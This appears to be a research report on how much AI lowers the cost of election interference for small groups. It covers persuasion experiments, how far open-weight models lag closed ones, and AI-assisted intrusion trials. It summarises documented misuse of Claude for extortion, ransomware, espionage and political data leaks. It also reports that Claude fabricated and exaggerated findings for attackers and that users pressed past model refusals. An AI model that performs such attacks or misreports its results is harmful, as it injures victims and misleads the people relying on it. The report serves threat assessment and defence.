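Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, much as in the first experiment. The overall figures are imprecise because effects varied widely between issues and sides, but the order was the same on immigration and on the minimum wage. All four models were much more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. This may be due to the characteristics of the people who initially opposed it, since the researchers could not randomly assign participants' existing views.

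Telling GPT-5 to use facts nearly halved its persuasive effect, although the same instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment. These drops challenge the *Science* study's finding that facts work best. Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate the style of 4,790 conversations, and found that prominent sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's views shifted. Urging people to do something, such as contact a politician, was associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it had only the simple instruction.

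The analysis of style is weak evidence about what persuades people, because a model may suggest action mainly to people it has already persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted claims rather than rating how prominent the evidence was, and covered hundreds of issues instead of two. Their finding probably holds for many models, but the best instruction clearly depends on the model. An attacker can change instructions for free but would need an experiment with thousands of people to learn reliably which ones work.

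The models' safeguards rarely interfered. Every model carried out the task in every conversation of the first experiment. In the second, Claude once refused to take a side and discussed both sides instead. Arguing about the minimum wage is a legitimate use, so companies have little reason to block it. The experiments did not test whether the models would help with an openly deceptive campaign.

### How far open-weight models lag

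An attacker who worries that a company might notice a campaign and close the account can use an open-weight model instead. These models are less capable, and researchers usually express the gap as a delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight models' scores on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

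Other estimates range from four months to ten. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may, deliberately or not, have prepared their open-weight models for the public questions, so the shorter estimates could understate the delay. The delay also varies by skill. Barry puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

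Even if open-weight models lag ten months behind closed ones, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would match the closed models of February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that out-persuaded the elite debaters. If persuasiveness keeps pace with general capability, anyone can now download a model that is more persuasive in a typed conversation than a debating champion.

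The relationship between the two is loose, as the comparison between Grok 3 and the newer GPT-4o showed. The open-weight models in the *Science* study dated from 2024 or earlier, but even they were persuasive. Llama 3.1 405B moved people's opinions by about 8 points without any persuasion training, close to the 8.3 points by which the debaters later moved them in a separate experiment with different issues and longer conversations.

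Many of the strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so a small group would have to rent hardware or use a smaller model. The performance gap between smaller and larger models is shrinking. Willison (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point lower on a general index than open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. A powerful desktop computer can run a 27-billion-parameter model.

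Access to the best model therefore helps but is not essential. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive commercial model led the best open-weight one by about 3 points when both had the scoring model. That gap could matter to a national party that talks to millions of voters, but a small group would lose far more from getting few replies than from using the open-weight model.

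## Computer intrusion by attackers with little skill

A small group might be able to disrupt an election by exploiting a weakness in a computer system, without having to find people willing to listen to it, as persuasion requires. If the group steals a party's emails or donor list and leaks them just before a vote, newspapers and rival politicians may publicize them.

A disruptive campaign could also use programming for tasks other than intrusion. Attackers can take down a website that tells people where to vote, but criminals have long sold such attacks as a service, so a lack of skill was rarely the obstacle. Building fake news sites and software for managing many accounts is ordinary programming, which AI already does about as well as a freelancer. Expertise was most obviously scarce in intrusion.

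AI could do work that used to need an expert, make experts faster, or let novices do something they couldn't before. Only help for novices adds new attackers, because experts were already a threat, and an AI that can do expert work may still need an expert to choose the right problem and notice mistakes.

### Expert tasks without an expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its security tests by the experience a person would need to pass them. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of experience, and expert tasks require ten or more. According to the technology news site DIGIT, AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that a model completed an expert task for the first time in 2025.

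Progress then seems to have sped up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for security tasks, at 80% reliability, was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Short tests leave out much of the planning that an intrusion requires, so AISI also built simulated networks. In one, the AI must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on this network and on a simulated industrial plant. Each generation did better than the one before.

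Results also improved by up to 59% when the researchers let a model process 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) instead of 10 million. This required no technical skill from the operator, so an attacker can make up for some inexperience by spending more on computing.

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the AI starts with access to the network, and nobody is there to notice an alarm and remove the AI from the network.

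### Faster experts and first-time attackers

Security contests give some idea of how much AI adds to people's skill. Hack The Box, which runs such contests, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The teams had three days to attempt 36 challenges, each a practice system with a hidden answer. Mitchell's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a gain from AI of up to 1.4-fold across all teams and up to 4.1-fold among elite teams. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* reports that early-career teams could complete more challenges with AI but were 12.5% slower on average.

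These figures suggest that AI mainly multiplies existing skill. But Hack The Box did not assign AI at random, and the elite teams that chose to use it may already have been better than the elite teams that did not.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that avoided that problem. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, a US research institution, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete operation.

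| Effect of access to AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, compared with no AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

In this trial, novices seemed to gain more from AI than skilled people did, the opposite of the contest result. However, the effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. The trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The speeds are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed.

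Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic knowledge and a reason to keep going. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those who were refused had to follow up three or more times.

This evidence went out of date almost immediately. The participants had used AI as a chatbot, which answers questions and leaves the person to do the work. The RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every one in under an hour, including those that people with AI help and eight hours to work had failed to solve. The total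 cost was less than $20.

The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably break into many systems that lack the latest security fixes, or will be able to very soon.

That conclusion is plausible, but researchers who knew the challenges, not novices, ran the agent in the follow-up, and a model once saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target. The practice systems also had no defenders. Someone with no training could probably repeat the result on a similar practice system if they could install the program. They might do much worse against an organisation that was watching for intruders, or fail to recognise which of its files were worth taking.

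In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small case study, a researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience used an AI agent on five contest challenges. The researcher solved four and missed one that only a quarter of the competing teams had solved. One engineer's results are weak evidence about novices in general, but they at least show that the agent did not need an experienced hacker to direct it.

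Some intrusions begin when an attacker tricks an employee, and AI's skill with words may matter as much in these cases as its skill with code. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) concluded that AI was most likely to help both skilled and unskilled attackers with this kind of deception. The report drew partly on a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying experience did security exercises using either ChatGPT or search engines.

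### Attackers who used Claude

Trials can't show what real attackers choose to do. The best public accounts of their choices come from Anthropic, which investigates people who misuse its Claude models. Its reports are detailed but selective, because Anthropic sees only what passes through its own systems and publishes its most notable cases. It also can't know how the same people would have done without AI.

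| Attacker | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal extorting money, 2025 | Found vulnerable organisations, broke in, sorted the stolen data, suggested ransom amounts and wrote the demands | Set the aim and supplied preferred methods and a cover story |
| A ransomware seller in the UK, 2025 | Wrote the difficult parts of the program and fixed its faults | Directed the development, advertised and sold it |
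| A Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | 80% to 90% of the hands-on work | Chose the targets and approved each major step |
| A lone French-speaking activist, 2026 | Developed tools, scouted targets and helped to break in | Chose political targets and published the stolen data |

The first two cases come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). The extortionist may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 but occasionally higher. The attacker gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which suggests they had some experience. AI probably replaced a skilled criminal's colleagues in this case, and Anthropic says one person can now have the impact of a whole team.

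The ransomware seller is a better example of a novice. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Anthropic judged from the seller's requests to Claude that this person could not write the encryption or solve technical problems without it. The seller still advertised working products on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, though Anthropic gives no figures for sales or victims. Claude gave the seller a new ability, but the buyers may have gained little, since criminals sold ransomware long before AI could write it.

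The same report describes North Korean workers who held remote programming jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They apparently could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude, but their work satisfied their employers. A state backed them, so they were not attackers with few resources, but their case shows that people can use AI to make up for missing skills in a real job as well as in an eight-hour exercise.

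In November 2025, Anthropic described a more ambitious operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A Chinese group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The group built a system that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

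The group relied mostly on publicly available security tools, so others could copy much of its approach. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret. A professional group could check these claims, but a novice might waste days on them or announce a leak of documents that were already public.

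The activist's case is the closest to election interference. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one person targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service, some of which listed people's political opinions.

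The activist then set up a leak site and a search engine where anyone could look up by name people connected with a political movement. The activist ran the operation for a month using stolen access to Claude, and so paid nothing for the AI.

This is good evidence that one person can now do work that used to require a team. It is weaker evidence about novices, because Anthropic does not establish how well the activist could program beforehand. Anthropic also does not report whether the leaks changed anyone's vote, though they could still harm the people named in them.

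In all the intrusions that Anthropic examined for its 2026 report, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with stolen data. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. The methods were mostly familiar, and the main change was that AI did the work.

### What original research costs

Few people can find a new flaw in an encryption method that specialists have already checked. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

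The flaw was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The model's attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was at risk.

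The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. AI therefore supplied the specialist knowledge, but the researcher was not a layperson. Anthropic also chose a problem whose answer it could test by running the attack. Mythos Preview took a week to find another attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

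Three people with a few thousand dollars cannot afford to pay $100,000, but most intrusions do not need original research. Exploiting a flaw that someone else has already found is much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

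| Task | Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of RAND's practice challenges | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | under $20 in total |
| One long attempt at AISI's 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 |
| An attack based on a published Firefox fix | GLM-5.3 | $1,000 for each of six releases |
| A new weakness in HAWK | Claude Mythos Preview | $100,000 |

The AISI figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and is the cost if the model uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens. These figures cover the use of the models but not the time of the people who set up and checked the work. Even so, an attacker who needs only known flaws may pay a hundredth or less of what original research costs.

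### Many more flaws, few of them exploited

AI has also greatly increased the number of known security flaws. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help. The count far exceeded the full-year forecast of about 66,000 that APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited in July, even though that forecast had already been raised 46% above the original.

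Attackers use very few of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck newly identified 495 flaws as exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Some of the 495 are older flaws, so 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a new one. The number newly identified as exploited rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number published rose 45%.

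The share of flaws that attackers exploit fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The share was also low among flaws that AI helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%.

A shortage of known flaws was evidently not what held most attackers back. Before a flaw is useful to an attacker, someone has to turn it into a working attack and find a worthwhile target that still has it. AI does not always help with this, at least when people use it carelessly. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,000 attack programs for flaws from 2025 and found that many of the AI-written ones did not work or were fakes. A novice who downloads one may be unable to tell it from a working program.

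But the number of attacks can grow even as the share falls. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds per month. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting public flaws faster, which fits the Firefox experiment.

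VulnCheck's figures partly support this. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, much as in the two previous years. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation can take months or years to emerge, so the effect of this year's surge may not yet be visible.

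For an election, the type of software affected matters more than the total number of flaws. A third of the flaws in Garrity's count were in content management systems, which many organisations use to run their websites. The activist who attacked European parties got into at least four sites through a flaw in such a system. One flaw can be enough for a small attack campaign if it gives access to the website of a local party that has not installed an update.

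### How soon attackers can download the same skill

Anthropic could close these attackers' accounts, but nobody can cut off someone running an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, such models trail closed ones by an estimated six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's index of security skills. GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open-weight model on that index in October 2026.

AISI's tests in July found a similar delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The seven-month delay is less certain because AISI used fewer networks than short tasks, but it suggests that open-weight models are further behind at sustaining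 a whole operation than at its separate parts.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attempt at the 32-step network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a little over half what it cost with Opus 4.6. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests, and anyone who downloads a model can often remove them. The refusals that slowed down RAND's participants would therefore be much less of an obstacle.

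Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. If GLM-5.2 is as good as Opus 4.6 at short tasks, attackers can probably get the same help without any company monitoring them. It matters more whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the biggest jumps in security skill that AISI has measured. Both date from April 2026, so a delay of six to seven months would mean comparable open-weight models arrive in October or November. AISI cautions that the delay it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

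## What AI does to the cost of a campaign

An intrusion consists almost entirely of skilled work, so an AI that does the work removes most of the cost. An AI that writes messages to persuade voters removes less of the cost, because the campaign also needs accounts, adverts and people willing to read or reply.

### Costs that AI leaves alone

Suppose a task makes up a share s of a campaign's total cost, and AI makes that task k times cheaper. As a fraction of the old total, the campaign now costs:

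new total = (1 − s) + s/k

The first term is the cost of everything AI doesn't affect, and the second is what remains of the task's cost with AI. Engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

An imaginary campaign costs $100,000, of which $40,000 goes to writers. If AI makes writing ten times cheaper, the writing costs $4,000 and the campaign $64,000. If AI makes writing a hundred times cheaper, the campaign costs $60,400. However cheap writing becomes, the campaign can't cost less than $60,000. The table gives the new total as a percentage of the old one.

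| Share of the cost that AI affects | Task 3 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 73% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 47% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| 99% | 34% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

If AI affects 40% of a campaign's cost, making that part three times cheaper achieves most of the possible saving. Beyond that, large savings require AI to affect more of the cost. A group can run a campaign for a hundredth of its old price only if AI affects at least 99% of the original cost, however cheap the AI is. Project Lakhta, which included the Internet Research Agency, spent about $12 million in 2016, so copying all of it for $12,000 would mean eliminating 99.9% of the cost.

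The formula assumes that the campaign still does the same things in the same quantities. A real campaign might spend the savings on more posts, or drop the expensive parts and accept a smaller audience. The formula is therefore a better guide to the cost of an old-style campaign than to what a small group would attempt.

### The price of a post

The best attempt to estimate k for political messages is by Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. It covers one task, writing short social media posts. A propagandist can pay people to write the posts, or pay them to check posts that a language model has written. Using the model is cheaper when:

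(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can generate and check a post than write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model, per post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit | 0 to 1 |

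The left-hand side is the cost of generating and checking one AI post, divided by the share of AI posts that are usable, because the propagandist also pays for the rejected ones. The right-hand side is the cost of a post written by hand.

With values from the middle of each range, a person earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs about 36 cents. Checking a post written by AI is six times faster than writing one, so it costs 6 cents, and generating the post adds about a cent. If three in four AI posts are usable, each usable post costs a little over 9 cents, about a quarter of the cost of one written by a person.

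Musser took the figures for wages and output from job adverts and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and Cyber Front Z, an apparently related Russian operation that expected 200 comments per shift. The speed of checking came from studies of programmers, because nobody had measured it for propagandists. To allow for the uncertainty, Musser repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges.

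On average, AI starts to save money when about 25% of its posts are usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. This is a low threshold, since GPT-3 missed the point in only two of the 18 propaganda articles that Goldstein and colleagues had it write. A propagandist wouldn't necessarily publish every article that stays on topic, though.

If 75% of posts are usable, the cost of content falls by about two thirds, which saves the propagandist about $3 million over 10 million posts (interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). With a highly reliable model, the cost falls by about 70%. So k is only about three as long as people check every post, and the imaginary $100,000 campaign would still cost about $73,000.

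These figures leave out fake accounts, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of them often costs more than producing the content. When it does, content is less than half of the total cost, so saving two-thirds on content cuts the total by less than a third. But the calculation also leaves out any benefit from better writing. Copied text and clumsy English have often helped investigators recognise fake accounts, and a language model is less likely to produce either.

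### What has changed by 2026

In 2023 Musser used a price of $60 per million tokens for text from GPT-4. OpenAI now charges $40 for its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and $0.50 for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. At 40 tokens per post, the text of 10 million posts would have cost $24,000 with GPT-4 and would now cost $16,000 with Astra or $200 with Luna. Real bills would be higher, because users also pay for the instructions they give the model and for any reasoning it generates before answering.

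Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls between threefold and a thousandfold each year, depending on the task and the level. Competition is one reason for the cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of its cheapest model by about 80% in July, when Chinese open-weight models were adding to the pressure on American companies to justify their prices.

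None of this changes the earlier result much, because paying people to check the posts costs far more than running the model. In the example with middle values, a free model would lower the cost of a usable post from 9 cents to 8.

Improving the quality of the posts matters more. If every post were usable, the price would drop to about 7 cents, and if nobody needed to check them, to a fraction of a cent. In 2023 Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, except those that only wanted to distract people and did not care how good each post was. Reviewers now have less to reject, because by 2024 the best models stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side in every short political message that Hackenburg and colleagues scored.

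A reviewer can still catch mistakes that expose the operation. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read the posts first. A campaign that accepts this risk and skips review can now make writing hundreds of times cheaper, rather than three times cheaper. For the imaginary campaign, that lowers the total cost from $73,000 to just over $60,000. The first, fairly unreliable models could have saved it $27,000, and progress since then saves another $13,000.

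AI companies can make a campaign more expensive by closing propagandists' accounts. Musser assumed that each closure costs the propagandist between half an hour and two hours of a worker's pay. If the only alternative were writing by hand, a company would have to detect misuse about once in every 25 outputs before a model with 75% usable outputs stopped being worth using. But if the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model with 70% usable outputs, monitoring adds at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

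### The price of a persuaded voter

A cheap post is no bargain if it changes nobody's mind. Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 study, therefore estimated the cost of a result:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation / effect of a conversation

The study puts the effect at 0.05, the gain in support for lower college fees that remained after five weeks. That is one additional supporter for every twenty conversations. The study calls each additional supporter a vote, although it measured support for a policy, not a candidate.

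To find out what a conversation costs, Chen and colleagues recruited people to talk to a chatbot. In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on adverts through Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. In March they offered a $1 gift card, which brought in 102 people for $264.35. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people on Prolific, including participants' pay and the platform's fees.

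| Method | Cost per person | Effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, people found through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 0.05 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 0.05 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 0.05 | $48 |
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.0005 | $100 |

According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the version published in a journal in 2026 gives almost the same range for the chatbot, $48 to $75.

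The AI accounts for about $0.05 of the $3.68, and adverts account for the rest. If the AI had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have been $73 instead of $74, so AI price cuts since 2025 hardly affect the result.

AI still saves money, because without it a person would have to do the talking. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and the person is as persuasive as the AI, a worker paid $5.47 an hour would add about 91 cents to the cost of finding each voter, bringing the cost per persuaded voter to $91. At $20 an hour, it would be $139. AI therefore saves about a fifth compared with cheap foreign labour and nearly half compared with an American wage. Nearly all of that saving was already available in early 2025.

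### How much depends on the discounts

The video advert looks expensive because Chen and colleagues assumed that it would have only 1% of its survey effect in a real campaign. People in the survey had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, whereas people on YouTube pay little attention to adverts. The assumption that the chatbot would keep all of its effect is much harder to defend.

The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, who estimated how much of the effect would remain one day after a real YouTube advert that viewers could not skip. Their median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest, on the grounds that field experiments often find minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. The choice makes an enormous difference:

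| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advert | Chatbot, Meta adverts | Chatbot, Meta adverts offering $1 | Chatbot, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| 60% | $2 | $123 | $88 | $80 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 | $377 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $5,280 | $4,780 |

The published comparison uses the advert's price if it keeps 1% of its effect and the chatbot's price if it keeps 100%. If the advert keeps the share that the experts' median estimate gives, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot keeps the same share and people reach it through ordinary Meta adverts, it costs $526 per persuaded voter. It costs less if people reach it by either of the other two routes.

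A conversation found through Meta costs as much as 74 views of the video, so the chatbot is better value only if a conversation is at least 74 times as effective as a view in the real world. If the video advert keeps 14% of its survey effect, the chatbot is worse value even if it keeps all of its own. If the advert keeps 1%, the chatbot has to keep at least 74%.

It might be fair to discount the chatbot less, because the experts were thinking about a video, which a viewer can ignore, while someone who types replies is paying at least some attention. But the people who came from Meta were less engaged than the survey participants. Of those who responded to the $1 offer, 59% never typed anything to the chatbot, and only 73 people typed more than once. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also found direct evidence that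 chatbots lose much of their effect in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they measured only about a tenth of the effect of one survey conversation.

The Prolific estimate is the easiest to defend without adjustment, because the experiment's participants also came from Prolific. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and persuade about 5,500.

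Other inputs are uncertain too:

- **The price of a view.** Google's data suggest $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Chen and colleagues used $50, which campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election. At Google's prices, even an advert that keeps 1% of its effect costs only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.
- **The lasting effect of a conversation.** The study's detailed results range from 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points across three questions about immigrants and college costs. The $74 estimate could therefore be anywhere from $53 to $102.
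- **Newer models.** In their later comparison of commercial models, Chen and colleagues measured an immediate effect on the fees question of about 20 points, compared with about 13 in the 2025 study. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the $74 would fall to about $47.

Making the AI more persuasive therefore lowers the cost far more than making it cheaper, but not enough to compete with an advert at $7. The advert would probably remain much cheaper under most reasonable assumptions. The study provides stronger evidence that finding people is expensive than that chatbots have made persuasion cheap.

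An attacker might not get these prices. Adverts run by a university may attract more replies than adverts from an unknown group, and a covert campaign has to hide who is paying. Both problems apply to adverts that recruit people to talk to a chatbot as much as to videos.

### Small groups and large organisations

A large organisation could always pay for writers, translators and programmers, so AI only lowers its costs. A group of three people can use AI to do work it previously had no one to do. Brundage and colleagues made essentially this argument in 2018.

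For a small group, the time AI saves may matter more than the money. One person writing 15 posts an hour needs about 670 hours to write 10,000 posts. That is four months of full-time work, which few volunteers can spare. Checking enough AI posts to get 10,000 usable ones takes about 150 hours, using the middle values in Musser's ranges. The 520 hours saved are worth less than $3,000 at the wages of a Russian troll factory.

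A group that uses AI also has fewer people who might leak information. The pay at Cyber Front Z became public because a reporter from the newspaper *Fontanka* applied for a job there and got an offer. No one can infiltrate an operation that way if it has no employees.

A rich attacker can't easily buy a better model for the purpose either. Musser compared adapting an open-weight model for $600 with training one from scratch for $4.6 million, assuming that the expensive model's posts would always be usable and the cheap one's would be usable 85% of the time. Training would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts, so even a government that runs many campaigns would do better to download the same model as everyone else.

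The opposing argument is that savings grow with volume. AI saves about 30 cents per post, or $3,000 on 10,000 posts and $3 million on 10 million. But few attackers post that much. In the data Twitter released on fake accounts from October 2018 to December 2021, which were incomplete, only three countries exceeded 10 million posts.

A large organisation can also use its savings to reach people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than generating it. On Chen and colleagues' figures, a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people for about $2.1 million, less than the $3 million saved on writing. The adverts would persuade 21,000 of them if 1% of the survey effect survived, or about 294,000 at the experts' median. A small group that spent its entire $5,000 budget on the same adverts would persuade between 50 and 700 people. *Polarization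 by Design* (2025) examines how elites could shape public preferences as AI makes persuasion cheaper.

Not every large organisation will use AI to save money. Musser suggests that a government department that gets its status from the size of its staff has little reason to replace them. Private firms that sell influence operations have more reason to cut costs, and they have plenty of customers. Governments paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020, according to public contracts. These firms may well gain more than ministries or volunteers, because they already have accounts and experience and keep whatever they save.

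For mass persuasion, the stronger argument is that large actors gain more from AI. AI lets many more small groups produce a competent campaign, but they still have to pay to show it to voters, and at these prices a few thousand dollars would rarely change an election.

But when skilled labour is nearly the whole cost of a campaign and someone else provides the audience, s in the formula is close to 1, and cheaper AI lowers almost the entire cost. The activist who attacked European parties in 2026 needed no team of writers or network of fake followers, and journalists or political rivals who publicise leaked files distribute them for free.

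## Reaching an audience

An attacker who has arguments but no stolen files must find an audience, because an argument has no effect until someone sees it.

AI mainly speeds up the writing of posts, but a post must also reach people before it can change their minds. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns with up to 100,000 software agents. A post can affect a simulated citizen only after the platform makes it visible and the citizen comes across it, and even then it may have no effect. Real posts have to pass through the same stages, though the simulation does not estimate how well real campaigns persuade people.

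An AI can write text on its own, but attention, accounts and trust all depend on other people. Readers have limited time, so a thousand times as many posts will not get a thousand times as much reading. Platforms decide which accounts to show and can remove them. Trust usually takes time, and some of the Internet Research Agency's accounts had years to build it. AI can write the everyday chat that makes an account look real, but people still decide whether to follow it.

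### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's posts

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds in the eight months before the 2016 election. It estimates that the agency's posts appeared in the feeds of about 32 million Americans, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%.

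In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the agency, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median user's feed contained none from the agency. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many of its posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly went to people who probably supported Donald Trump already.

About 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to foreign campaigns came from retweets by ordinary accounts that the users followed. The agency therefore depended on a few successful accounts and on real people sharing their posts. If AI lets an attacker run ten times as many accounts, most of the new ones may reach hardly anyone.

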